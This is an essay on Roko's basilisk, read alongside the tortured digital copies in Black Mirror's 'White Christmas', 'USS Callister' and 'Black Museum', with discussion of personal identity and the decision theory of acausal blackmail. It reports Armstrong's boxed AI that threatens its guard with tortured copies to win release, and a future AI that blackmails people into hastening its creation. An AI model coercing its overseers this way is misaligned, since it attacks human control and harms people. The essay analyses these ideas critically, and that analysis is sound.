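# Roko's Basilisk and the Tortured Digital Copies of Black Mirror's "White Christmas"

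## Roko's argument, the three episodes and who has compared them

Roko's basilisk is an argument that a future AI, though otherwise benevolent, could have reason to punish people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded and where decision theory was a regular subject. The argument and the AI in it are named after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument would supposedly put a person at risk. In popular retellings, the AI punishes people by torturing simulated copies of them, since they may have died before it exists.

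Three episodes of Charlie Brooker's British anthology series *Black Mirror*, "White Christmas" (2014), "USS Callister" (2017) and "Black Museum" (2017), feature tormented digital copies of people. These copies are running software duplicates of particular people, with the same memories and character, and they can suffer. "USS Callister" reminded at least two writers of the basilisk. How good the comparison is depends on which part of Roko's argument one compares with the episodes.

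### The argument in steps

Roko was writing about people who might give money to reduce existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the passage LessWrong quotes from the post, Roko raises the "ominous possibility" that a future superintelligent AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about these risks and gave less than all their disposable income. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to an act that one would otherwise have no reason to carry out. Roko thought the prospect of punishment would get people to give more, which would make a good outcome more likely.

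Laid out in order, and with "help" standing for donations or any other contribution, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A powerful and benevolent AI will one day exist.
2. That AI wants its creation to have come sooner.
3. It can punish people who knew that it might exist and did not help.
4. People who expect this punishment will help, in order to avoid it.
5. The AI therefore has reason to punish those who did not help.

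The second step relies on the AI's benevolence. If such a machine could end disease or prevent a nuclear war, each year without it means more deaths, and a threat that brought it about a year earlier might seem worth the harm. Roko conceded that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge an act by how much welfare it produces overall. The fourth step works only on people who have thought about the AI, and Roko expected the AI to single them out. Critics on the forum mostly attacked the fifth step. Once the AI exists, potential donors have already given their money or kept it, so hurting them changes nothing. Roko's reply depends on some unusual theories of rational choice.

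Roko offered all this as a reason never to build such an AI. He was arguing against coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Yudkowsky's term for a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals on its own in a way compatible with moral progress. If a machine that faithfully followed humanity's considered values would end up blackmailing and punishing people, he argued, then building it would be bad for those same values. Many later readers thought he was arguing the opposite. RationalWiki, a website critical of LessWrong, was for several years the main source on the affair, and according to LessWrong, RationalWiki's editors took Roko to be promoting Yudkowsky's AI programme. That misreading probably contributed to the popular image of the basilisk as a kind of recruiting pitch.

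Neither the five steps nor the quoted passage mentions copies. In the passage, Roko writes of punishing donors, some of whom could easily be alive when the AI arrives. Copies enter the argument when the AI arrives too late to reach people in person, and the third step must then also assume that hurting a copy is a way of hurting the person it duplicates. Most later versions also widen the group of victims from Roko's potential donors, who knew about existential risks and held some money back, to anyone who has heard of the idea and done nothing.

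### The copies in the three episodes

"White Christmas", first broadcast by Channel 4 on 16 December 2014, features two digital copies of people. Matt (Jon Hamm) and Joe (Rafe Spall) are in a remote cabin on Christmas Day, telling each other how they came to be there. Matt used to train "cookies", digital copies of customers that a company sells to them as household assistants, on the theory that a copy knows its owner's preferences best. The word also refers to the egg-shaped device that holds the copy. A woman named Greta has ordered a cookie, but her copy refuses to do the job when she learns what it is. Matt then changes how fast time passes for the copy, so that she spends six months alone in an empty space with nothing to do while he waits a few seconds, and after that she runs the house.

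*Mind Crimes*, a Sci-fi Interfaces essay on the design of the cookie, points out that Greta's copy no longer needs food or sleep, and asks why a company able to remove those needs left in the need for stimulation. The essay also recalls Matt's remark that when a trainer pushes a copy too far, the company sells the copy to the games industry as cannon fodder.

The second copy is Joe. He believes he has shared the cabin with Matt for five years, and he finally confesses that he killed his former fiancée's father and left a young girl alone in the house. She wandered out into the snow and froze to death. The cabin turns out to be the inside of a cookie, and Matt has been working for the police, who will use the confession to convict the original Joe, the man whose mind was copied. With the case closed, an officer sets the copy running at 1,000 years a minute, with Wizzard's "I Wish It Could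 Be Christmas Every Day" on repeat. One hour for the officer is 60,000 years for the copy. Greta's six months produced an obedient assistant, but Joe's sentence gains the police nothing, since they already have his confession.

Robert Daly, in "USS Callister", acts on his own, without customers or a court. He co-founded a virtual-reality game company and is its chief technology officer, but his colleagues treat him badly. At home he keeps a private version of the game, modelled on his favourite space series, and fills it with copies of those colleagues, made from DNA left on coffee-cup lids and other office rubbish. (DNA holds no memories. An early draft of the script included an implant that recorded whatever a person saw and heard, but Brooker cut it as too much detail.) Inside the game Daly is captain and the copies are his crew. When the copy of a new programmer, Nanette Cole, refuses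 to cooperate, he removes her face, leaving her to suffocate "without the ability to die", in the words of Netflix Tudum's *Black Mirror 'USS Callister' Recap, Episode Explained*. He turns another crew member into a monster. To punish the copy of his business partner, James Walton, he made a copy of Walton's young son and killed the boy in front of him.

The originals go to work each day and know nothing about their copies. The copies find the real Nanette's intimate photographs and use them to blackmail her into stealing the DNA samples from Daly's flat. The copies then escape into the public version of the game, leaving Daly trapped in the private one as it disappears around him.

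"Black Museum", released on 29 December 2017, the same day as "USS Callister", makes the torment a paid attraction. Rolo Haynes, who owns a roadside museum of crime, persuaded a death-row prisoner, Clayton Leigh, to sign over the rights to his digital self. After the execution, visitors pull a lever to electrocute a conscious hologram of Leigh, and each takes home a souvenir copy of him fixed in the moment of electrocution. According to The Independent's review, after human rights protests thinned the crowds, the remaining customers were rich white supremacists who shocked him ever more brutally. Leigh's daughter eventually transfers Haynes's own mind into the hologram and pulls the lever on him. Another exhibit is a toy monkey holding the mind of a woman who was once in a coma and can now communicate only through the toy's two recorded phrases.

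A sequel, "USS Callister: Into Infinity" (2025), adds a copy kept for his labour. Walton had Daly copied years earlier, and the copy has been building the game nonstop ever since, according to Netflix Tudum's *Black Mirror 'USS Callister: Into Infinity' Ending Explained*.

### Who has made the comparison

The clearest link between the basilisk and these episodes is one sentence in a review by Nick Statt, *In Black Mirror's USS Callister, the true villains are real-world tech moguls*. The Verge published it on 2 January 2018, four days after Netflix released the fourth series. Statt first discusses "White Christmas", which he wrongly places in the third season, and describes its cookies as simulations that people make of themselves to use as slaves. He suggests that in "USS Callister" the same technology has stayed secret, so one man can do as he likes with it. He then lists earlier treatments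 of victims caught in an endless malevolent fantasy, starting with the basilisk, "a posited far-future AI that would torture reconstructed digital simulations of our ...". He follows it with a *Twilight Zone* episode about a boy with godlike powers and a *Star Trek* episode about a crewman who acts out his grievances on simulated colleagues.

Statt's line accurately describes the punishment in the retellings, and the simulated minds connect it with Daly's ship. But he leaves out nearly everything else in the argument, including that the AI is benevolent, that it punishes only people who knew of it and did not help, and that the threat is meant to get the AI built sooner. Without these details, the victims are simply "us", picked for no reason, and the AI is a sadist. Statt also counts the basilisk as speculative fiction, whereas Roko presented it as an argument about what a certain kind of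 machine would do.

Statt prefers a human villain. He finds murderous computers stale and thinks no AI would build a prison out of an old television show. In his view, Daly's pettiness and taste for make-believe make him "a more compelling villain than any evil machine god" and bring him closer to the real danger, which is powerful technology executives whom nobody checks. This is a good reading of the episode, but it is less relevant to the basilisk than it appears, because Roko's AI is not supposed to be evil and his argument is about its motive, which Statt never mentions.

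Statt thinks "USS Callister" owes most to Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), in which a military computer exterminates all but five people and tortures the survivors endlessly because humans created it. Andrew Liptak's *Trapped in the machine* also compares Ellison's story with the episode and its sequel. Roko's AI has the opposite grievance, since it would punish people for not creating it.

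Three days after Statt's review, Jason Mansfield (2018) made the comparison in the title of a blog post, *Black Mirror - S4E1: Roko's Basilisk*. Mansfield is a software engineer in San Diego, and his post is a few sentences long. He liked the episode and it reminded him of the basilisk, which he considers a silly product of the human brain and tells his readers to look up. He doesn't explain why he made the connection. The post is evidence that someone who already knew the idea could watch Daly's crew and think of it at once, but it is hard to conclude more from it.

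A modest web search found no named commentator who specifically links the basilisk to the other two episodes, "White Christmas" and "Black Museum". Statt comes closest, discussing "White Christmas" in one paragraph and the basilisk in the next. People may well make the connection in conversation or on forums, but a sentence in a review and a very short blog post, both from the same week, do not show that the comparison is widespread.

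Emily Gorcenski's October 2022 essay *Zuckerberg's Basilisk* discusses both the basilisk and *Black Mirror*. She imagines that the algorithms running a future virtual world reward people for handing over their data by giving them a rich digital afterlife. Those who knew the stakes and refused survive only as crude, incomplete versions of themselves. Her scenario is much closer than Statt's to Roko's reasoning, because it keeps the knowledge, the refusal and the incentive, all of which Statt leaves out. However, her *Black Mirror* example is "San Junipero", not "White Christmas". In "San Junipero", the heroine must choose between a natural death and a happy simulated life, which Gorcenski contrasts with the coerced afterlife she imagines.

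Writers concerned with the suffering of digital minds have used "White Christmas" for other purposes. Max Daniel's talk to effective altruists, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, opens with Greta's six months of confinement to introduce s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale in the future. He asks his listeners to imagine a large population of such copies confined for life. He thinks deliberate cruelty is perhaps the least plausible way this could happen, and he gives more attention to accidents and to conflict between AI systems. The essay at Sci-fi Interfaces connects the cookies with mind crime, Nick Bostrom's term for wrong done to a conscious mind inside a computer. Its example is a superintelligence that repeatedly simulates a whole inhabited planet to forecast disasters. The simulated people suffer terribly as a by-product of the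 forecasts, not as part of a threat.

Brooker has traced the episodes to other sources. Greta's story grew out of a comic idea about a consciousness in a toaster, and Joe's ending drew on Stephen King's story "The Jaunt" and the last episode of the television series *Sapphire & Steel*. "USS Callister" came partly from the *Twilight Zone* episode that Statt spotted, and Leigh's exhibit came from an earlier plan for a ghost story about a digital prisoner whom people repeatedly electrocute. A later episode, "Plaything" (2025), does refer to the basilisk.

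## Would a tortured copy be you?

### How copies entered the argument

RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes a longer extract from Roko's post, in which he imagines a future of "fun and plenty" for people who currently ignore existential risks and "a living hell" for many of those trying to reduce them, perhaps the less generous half. The extract does not mention copies, but according to RationalWiki's summary of the rest of the post, the AI might simulate donors to predict how they will behave, and then punish the simulations to influence the originals. Copies were therefore probably part of Roko's idea.

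Retellings of Roko's Basilisk made the digital copies central. In June 2014 a user of the community site MetaFilter started a thread called *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014) and warned readers that it might have endangered "(a perfect future simulation of) you". The journalist Tom Chivers tells a more elaborate version in *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). In a passage that West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) reproduces, the AI threatens to make a perfect copy of your mind and "torture it for billions of subjective years", meaning years as the copy experiences them. The reasoning, as Chivers explains it, is that a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so making one is equivalent to bringing you back to life. In The Daily Omnivore's *Roko’s Basilisk* (2023), the AI builds a virtual reality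 simulation for the torture. Some newer summaries again mention only punishment.

The AI could use copies to threaten people who die before it exists, but relying on copies makes the argument harder to believe. It then works only if software can suffer, the AI can reconstruct a person it has never met, and that person has some reason to fear what happens to the reconstruction.

### Can a copy suffer?

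The episodes leave no doubt that the copies suffer, since the audience watches the torment from inside the cookie or the game. In "White Christmas" the people outside tell themselves that a cookie is only code. Sci-fi Interfaces compares this to excusing cruelty to humans because they are "just atoms".

The essay also considers whether the suffering could be fake. In the comedy *The Good Place*, whenever someone approaches the reset button of an artificial assistant called Janet, she begs for her life and shows a photograph of her children, then admits that it is a stock photo. A perfect version of Janet would be what philosophers call a zombie, which behaves exactly like a conscious being but feels nothing. Sci-fi Interfaces answers that Greta's copy duplicates a conscious mind, so the copy must be conscious too. That settles the question within the story, but as an argument about real software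 it assumes the disputed claim that a program that reproduces the workings of a brain also reproduces its experiences.

Many philosophers think a digital copy of a person would feel pain. In David Chalmers's well-known argument for this, a surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, including any complaints of pain, and it is hard to say which chip would end the pain. Max Daniel adds, in a 2017 talk for the Foundational Research Institute that opens with Greta's copy, that most current views in the philosophy of mind allow artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers have drawn up a roadmap for emulating brains.

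By contrast, HedWeb, the website of the philosopher David Pearce, argues that intelligence and feeling can exist without each other. Computers already beat people at many tasks without any hint of consciousness, while some very stupid animals suffer horribly. This is a good reason not to infer feeling from intelligence, but it is a weaker argument against feeling in digital copies, which, unlike a chess program, would reproduce the organisation of a person's brain. The case that a copy could suffer therefore depends on how closely the program resembles a brain.

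In *a simulacrum of revenge*, a story on the physicist Anthony Aguirre's website, a djinn wants to make a simulated human suffer. It finds a mathematical shortcut that gives the human's physical state at any chosen moment without calculating the moments in between, and then begins to worry about how many moments it has to calculate. Nobody knows whether the human would suffer at all if the djinn calculated only a tenth of them. The same doubt applies to any claim about how many years a piece of software has lived through.

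The police in "White Christmas" run Joe's copy at 1,000 years a minute, which is 1,440,000 years per day outside, or about 526 million times normal speed. If Matt's wait of a few seconds for Greta's copy is five seconds, her six months pass at only about three million times normal speed. Chivers's punishment is longer still, but at Joe's rate the AI could simulate a billion subjective years in less than two years. Running a copy faster shortens the wait, but unless something like the djinn's shortcut works, each subjective year needs the same number of computing steps at any speed.

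Daniel uses the episode to introduce s-risks, and Sci-fi Interfaces uses it to make a charge of mind crime. These are the two main uses other writers make of it, and both require only a conscious program that can suffer, whether or not it copies anyone. Neither involves blackmail. Daniel says Greta's story is not an s-risk, since he reserves the term for suffering that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. He also worries that people could hurt huge numbers of the first conscious programs without noticing, because those programs could not use language.

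### Rebuilding the dead

Apart from the crew that Daly makes, the copies in the three episodes all come from people who were alive when copied. In "White Christmas" the company implants a cookie in Greta's head and removes it once it has copied her mind. The basilisk cannot do this to someone who died before it existed, so it would have to work from whatever that person left behind.

RationalWiki describes the AI as deducing the person from first principles, and objects that this would require an enormous amount of data that no longer exists and that nobody could recover without reversing entropy. When a brain decays, the arrangement of its connections disperses into heat and chemical changes. Emails, photographs and other people's memories survive, but many different minds could have written the same emails. Suppose a woman read about the basilisk in 2014, thought about it on the train home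 and told nobody. The AI would have to recover those thoughts, since they are its reason for punishing her.

The AI could instead create many candidate minds that all fit the evidence, in the hope that one matched the original person. But most of the minds it tortured would then be people who had never existed before. RationalWiki reports that some LessWrong users still took reconstruction seriously enough to look for ways to erase the evidence of themselves.

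"USS Callister" comes closest to this part of the argument, because Daly copies people from traces of their DNA, without scanning their brains. But DNA holds no memories, and the episode doesn't explain how the copy of Nanette remembers her life. Recreating those memories would be the hardest step for the basilisk.

Owlmirror, a commenter on Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, noticed a deeper problem. Roko's AI is in a hurry because people are dying whom it could have saved. If it can accurately reconstruct the dead, it can save those people later and has no need to hurry. If it cannot, it cannot reconstruct you either, and it "is torturing a stranger". Owlmirror also found a way around this problem, which is that the AI might be able to copy only living brains or brains that someone has frozen and preserved. It then could not copy most people who die before it arrives.

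Owlmirror's dilemma exposes an inconsistency in the popular version of the basilisk. If a copy is enough like you that punishing it counts as punishing you, then a benevolent AI could also rescue the dead by copying them, which would undo most of the deaths that supposedly justify the threat. Some reasons for haste would remain, because people suffer while they wait and humanity might destroy itself before anyone builds the AI.

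### Whose pain is it?

Suppose the AI overcomes these obstacles and makes an excellent copy. The threat is aimed at you, so you need a reason to fear the copy's pain. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky thinks that a second running instance of you is as much you as the first, rather than something like a twin who shares your past, and that you should care about it accordingly. The article traces this view to a 1990s mailing list of futurists called the Extropians, and remarks that holding it gives a being that can copy minds considerable power over you.

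Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the fullest philosophical case for something like this view. Parfit imagines a machine on Earth that scans his body, destroys it and sends the data to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica. The replica remembers Parfit's life and carries on with his plans. On the psychological-continuity view, a later person is you if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them to you, provided nobody else has an equal claim. If those chains can have any cause, the replica is Parfit.

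In Parfit's next version of the story, a new scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so he spends a few days dying on Earth while his replica is healthy on Mars. The two men can talk to each other, so they are two people and cannot both be Parfit. Parfit concludes that psychological connection is what matters, rather than identity, and he thinks that dying while your replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival.

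On this view, the basilisk's copy of you has a stronger claim to be you than Greta's copy in "White Christmas" has to be her. Greta is still alive when her copy wakes up, so two people have a claim to be her. If someone died decades before the AI was built, a single accurate copy would have no such rival and could count as that person, much as Chivers describes. That would no longer be true if the AI made a thousand copies, although Parfit would say that each of them might still have what matters.

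But Parfit's view also weakens the threat of the longest punishments. He thought that a person could reasonably care less about their own distant future, because fewer direct connections of memory and character reach that far. After a billion years of torture, it is doubtful that any of your memories or character would remain, or that you have more reason to fear the last million years than to fear a stranger's suffering. Sci-fi Interfaces makes a similar point about Greta's copy, which starts to diverge from her the moment it wakes and then goes through a trauma she never had. It would soon have to guess at her preferences, such as how she likes her toast.

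Bernard Williams's "The Self and the Future" (1970) gives a reason to doubt that fear of future pain depends on keeping your memories. Most people would still be frightened if they learned that someone was going to replace their memories with another person's and then torture them. If so, they fear pain in their own body, and a software copy doesn't have that body. David Chalmers takes a position in between. According to the summary *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, he prefers gradual uploading, in which the mind moves into a machine by stages, and counts it as a form of survival. The basilisk's victims are already dead, so it can't upload them gradually.

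Most people who meet the basilisk online agree with Williams without having read him. "A future copy of me is still not me", one MetaFilter user wrote. The blogger at Freethought Blogs goes further and doubts that even their own future self will be the same person. A post on West Coast Stat Views calls the idea of conscious characters in a simulation unsettling but questions why it should matter much that one of them has your name. The torture would still be harmful, and a decent person might give money to spare a stranger a billion years of pain. But the AI could then get the same result by threatening to torture any stranger, as another commenter at Freethought Blogs observed, so it wouldn't need to copy you.

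"White Christmas" seems to support the sceptics. The real Greta lives comfortably while her copy runs the house, and nothing that happens inside the cookie hurts her. Sci-fi Interfaces argues that she must know what the copy is and accept it. If the suffering of a copy in her own kitchen does not trouble her, it is hard to see why the suffering of a copy in the far future should make anyone donate.

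Her comfort proves less than it seems to, because the original would be expected to feel that way after the operation. Beforehand, she could have reasoned that two people would soon remember lying on the operating table, and that one of them would wake up inside an egg. On Parfit's view, she had good reason to be afraid then. In the basilisk scenario there is no comfortable original, so the victim could wake up only as the tortured copy.

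### You may already be the copy

Even if a copy of you would be somebody else, the threat can still be personal, because you may be the copy.

RationalWiki credits this idea to Stuart Armstrong, who posted "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong in February 2010, five months before Roko's post, and says that Roko did not use it. In Armstrong's scenario, quoted in the MetaFilter thread, an AI locked in a box threatens its guard, Dave. Unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him, all in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, and torture each copy that refuses to release it for a thousand subjective years. The AI then asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

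Adam Elga had already analyzed this kind of threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. In the paper, Dr. Evil is safe in a fortress on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The Force tells him that it has made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the fortress, who is reading the same message and having exactly the same experiences. It will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr. Evil, and that he ought to surrender if he fears torture more than he wants to carry out his plans.

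To show that the odds are even, Elga adds a coin toss. Researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, and whatever the result they duplicate a sleeping man called Al. When Al wakes up, there are four possibilities: heads or tails, and Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about what he should believe:

1. The probability of heads is 10%.
2. The probability of heads, given that he is Al, is 10%.
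3. The probability of heads is also 10% given that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

Claims 2 and 3 together imply that "tails and Al" and "tails and the duplicate" are equally likely. Tails has a probability of 90%, so each gets 45%. By claim 2, "heads and Al" is then 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and the duplicate". Al therefore has a 50% chance of being Al.

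The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it by imagining that the researchers wake only Al after heads and only the duplicate after tails, keeping the other in a coma. Whoever wakes up knows that one of the two combinations in claim 3 is true, but has learned nothing about the coin. They should therefore still put heads at 10%.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks the even split is a mistake. He argues that not knowing which person you are is different from knowing that the chances are equal. He also shows that the principle breaks a standard rule of probability when there are infinitely many duplicates, because each possible serial number then has a probability of zero, yet it is certain that you have one of them. He regards this as good evidence against Elga's principle but not a decisive refutation. The difference may not matter much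 for Dr. Evil, because a serious chance of torture gives him a reason to surrender even if the odds aren't exactly even.

The basilisk's supposed victims have much less reason than Dr. Evil to think they are copies, because he is certain that his duplicate exists. Elga's principle compares people only within a single world, and he calls it absurd to give equal weight to every scenario that would feel the same from inside. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that an AI will make an exact copy of them should, on the simplest reckoning, put their chance of being that copy at one in two thousand. If the AI would make a million copies, their chance of being one of them would be close to one in a thousand but not above it. Each copy must also share your present experience exactly, which is a far stricter requirement than having roughly your memories and character, and an AI working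 from old emails is unlikely to meet it.

One MetaFilter user asked why a cruel AI would give a simulated person 35 dull years before starting the torture. It wouldn't have to, since Armstrong's copies begin only five minutes before the choice, with their memories already in place. In RationalWiki's account of Roko's post, the AI also has a reason to simulate the period before the punishment, which is to find out what people would do.

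Joe is the episode's best illustration of this reply. His copy does not suspect he is software until after he has confessed, which shows that a copy could be completely wrong about what it is. But the original Joe is in police custody while the copy is in a snowbound cabin, so their experiences are quite different and Elga's principle does not apply to them. A better-informed copy might have worked out from the cabin that he was software. To reproduce Dr. Evil's position, the police would have had to put the copy in an identical cell and question both men in the same words.

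If you are the copy, though, the AI already exists, so your donations can't help create it. One commenter at Freethought Blogs suggests that your choice still matters, because an exact copy and its original will make the same choice. If you choose to help, the original did too, and the AI has no reason to punish you.

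## Why would anyone torture the copy?

### What the tormentors want

In Roko's argument, the punishment is meant to make people who foresee it help the AI while they still can. None of the tormentors in the three episodes has a similar aim.

Matt's motive comes closest to the basilisk's. He makes refusing to work more painful for Greta's copy than working. He has no grudge against her and would have been happy if she had agreed at once. But he hurts the same copy he wants to put to work, and he is trying to influence what she does next, not what the original Greta did before the operation.

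Daly uses Matt's method when he removes Nanette's face until she gives in. He also kills the copy of Walton's son, and Walton is still so frightened by this that he at first won't join the escape. But Daly is mostly taking revenge for how people treat him at work. If he wanted his real colleagues to behave better, he would have to tell them what happens to their copies, and he keeps it secret.

The police torture Joe's copy only after he has confessed. Peters (2020), in *When Your Motherboard Replaces the Pearly Gates*, quotes the exchange between the two officers. One turns up the speed, remarks "There's a proper sentence", and offers to switch the copy off instead. The other tells him to leave it on for Christmas. They think Joe deserves it, and they decide within seconds. Nish also acts from retribution when she electrocutes Haynes, but her reason is far more personal. Haynes himself acted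 for money, selling tickets to customers who paid for Leigh's pain.

In the clearest case of blackmail in these episodes, copies blackmail an original. Daly's crew can blackmail the real Nanette because their message reaches her, but an AI that does not exist yet cannot send a message.

### A threat that nobody sends

LessWrong uses two agents, Alice and Bob, to explain how a threat might work without being made. Alice lives first, and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob's code makes him do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice has read the code, so she knows this before Bob exists. If she is certain that he will exist one day, she seems to have a reason to pay. This is known as acausal blackmail, in which the blackmailer never has to make the threat because the victim predicts it.

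Whether Bob would punish her depends on how he makes decisions. Under causal decision theory, the standard view among philosophers, an agent chooses an act based on what it will cause. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either paid or kept her money, and punishing her would not get him anything he wants. Alice can see from his code that he reasons this way, so she keeps the money.

Logical decision theories can give a different answer. The usual introductory example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. If you both cooperate, you get $10 each, and if you both defect, you get $1 each. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. A causal decision theorist defects because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets $1. A logical decision theorist cooperates because the two of you are bound to choose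 alike, so the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they will give the same answer to the same sum. An agent should therefore ask what would follow from each answer its decision procedure could give, including wherever someone else is accurately predicting that answer.

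Alice's prediction is an example of this, because she has to go through Bob's reasoning in her head to work out what he will do. Her model reaches the same conclusion he does, so she paid if his reasoning ends in punishment and kept her money if it ends in mercy. If Bob reasons this way, he can see punishing as part of a policy that made Alice pay, even though the punishment causes nothing in the past.

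Roko wrote that the AI "may have precommitted", but precommitment does not always remove the need for an unusual decision theory. Causal decision theorists approve of precommitting when it will influence somebody. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a case in which it won't. A blackmailer has obtained an AI's original code and will use it to predict whether the AI would pay. The AI then gets the chance to rewrite itself so that it could never pay. If it follows causal decision theory, it turns down the chance, because rewriting itself now cannot change the code that the blackmailer already holds.

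The basilisk would be in a similar position. Donors in 2010 had to predict its behaviour decades before it could commit to anything, so an AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to commit to punishing them. It would need a logical decision theory from the start, or its builders would have to program the threat into it. Those builders could announce the threat, which would make it ordinary extortion using an AI.

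### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky invented timeless decision theory, the logical decision theory that Roko relied on, and he does not think it supports the basilisk. In a 2014 Reddit comment quoted on LessWrong, he starts with an objection that critics on the forum had already raised, that the AI gains nothing by punishing people after the fact. He adds that punishment uses up resources. He admits that this objection depends on causal decision theory. Anyone who thinks rational agents can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma already has a possible answer to it.

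His other objections apply even if Roko was right about decision theory. The AI would rather have you believe in the punishment than use resources to carry it out. If fear alone makes you donate, the AI already has your money and can skip the torture. The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in 1983. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a mildly harmful toxin the next afternoon. You will have the money before you have to drink, so you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Since you know this at midnight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it.

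Alice can rule out a bluff because she has read Bob's code. Yudkowsky's last objection is that no human is in her position. He wrote that "literally nobody on Earth", himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they were trying to be. Someone who has read a blog post can imagine an AI that punishes people as easily as one that doesn't. The real AI has no reason to act as they imagine, because they haven't worked through its reasoning in either case.

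This seems the most damaging objection, since it does not depend on which decision theory is correct. It is not quite conclusive, because prediction need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein argue that it is sensible to cooperate with an opponent who will make the same choice as you only 90% of the time, though you still know a great deal about such an opponent.

Yudkowsky also denied that an AI that tortured people could count as friendly, since torture and blackmail go against what most people value. Roko would presumably answer that the lives saved outweigh the harm.

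### Refusing to pay

Even if Alice could read Bob's code, she might still do better to refuse, because Bob gains nothing by threatening her if he can tell that she never gives in. In his angry first reply to Roko in 2010, Yudkowsky called it obvious that one should accept acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore acausal blackmail.

In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the victim to pay. A causal decision theorist who receives the demand pays because $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000, which is why the blackmailer chose that victim. She never sends the demand to an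 agent who would refuse to pay even after receiving it.

Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer, because a refuser loses the full million each time that happens. At an error rate of 0.09%, a refuser loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a reliable payer loses. Above 0.1%, paying is better. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that refusing while holding the letter looks odd, but argue that people known to refuse end up richer.

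A determined blackmailer might respond by committing to punish refusers whatever they do, which gives each side a reason to commit first. Yudkowsky has discussed such races in another context, a game where two players get nothing unless they agree how to split some money. If he thinks $5 is a fair share and the other player insists on $6, he agrees slightly less than five times in six. The other player can then expect a little under $5 on average, and so gains nothing by being greedy. LessWrong concedes that nobody has turned this kind of reasoning into a general proof that logical decision theories are safe from blackmail, but nobody has proved that they give in to it either.

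### How many people have to give in?

The blackmailer with the program ruins herself if her victim refuses, so she has to choose her victim carefully. A powerful AI would lose very little by punishing someone, so it might withstand many refusals. A hypothetical example shows how many.

Say that one person's help, given before the AI exists, is worth 100 to it, and that punishing one person who refused costs it 1. A share *p* of the people who foresee the threat give in. Once the AI exists, it has already received whatever help it is going to get, so each punishment loses 1 whatever *p* was. But suppose that the AI's policy is to punish everyone who refuses, and that people predicted this correctly. The policy is then worth, per person,

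100*p* − (1 − *p*) = 101*p* − 1.

This is positive only if *p* is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. If 50 people in 1,000 give in, the AI gains 5,000 from their help and spends 950 on punishing the rest. If only 5 give in, it gains 500 and spends 995. If nobody does, it gains nothing and spends 1,000.

The formula assumes that people can tell a punishing AI from a bluffing one. If they can, the 1% threshold seems to favor Roko's argument, since most frightening ideas persuade at least one person in a hundred. To illustrate Yudkowsky's point about bluffing, suppose instead that the same 50 people donate out of fear whatever the real AI is like. The AI then gets its 5,000 either way, and torturing the other 950 only loses it 950.

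The formula also leaves out people who react to the threat by fighting the AI. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) recalls a commenter who told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's research institute, rather than more donations. Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. If 50 of the 1,000 people help and another 50 do equal damage to the project, the gains cancel out and the AI still has to spend resources on the punishments. A commenter under Bensinger's post jokingly threatened to build a rival AI that cared only about paperclips unless the first one went far out of its way to please him. The AI does depend on people until it exists, so they could set conditions too.

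The cost of 1 covers the computing but hardly the suffering. A benevolent AI would count a billion years of torture as a terrible loss in itself. If each punishment had a cost of 1,000, the policy would be worthwhile only if more than 10 people in 11 gave in. Benevolence is why Roko's AI wants to exist sooner, but it also makes carrying out the threat worse for the AI. Daly, by contrast, enjoys punishing his crew, so his cost is below zero and he would do it even if it never changed anyone's behaviour.

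An AI that could predict each person separately, as the blackmailer does, would do better still by threatening only those who would give in. Those people would all help, and the AI would have no reason to punish anyone else, so nobody would be tortured. In this model, torture happens only if the AI makes mistakes or applies one rule to everybody.

### If the police had warned Joe

A small change to the plot of "White Christmas" would give the police a sensible motive. Suppose the state announces that it will copy every convicted murderer and torture the copy for millions of subjective years, and Joe hears about this a year before he visits his former fiancée's father. If he cares what happens to his copy, he has a reason to stay away.

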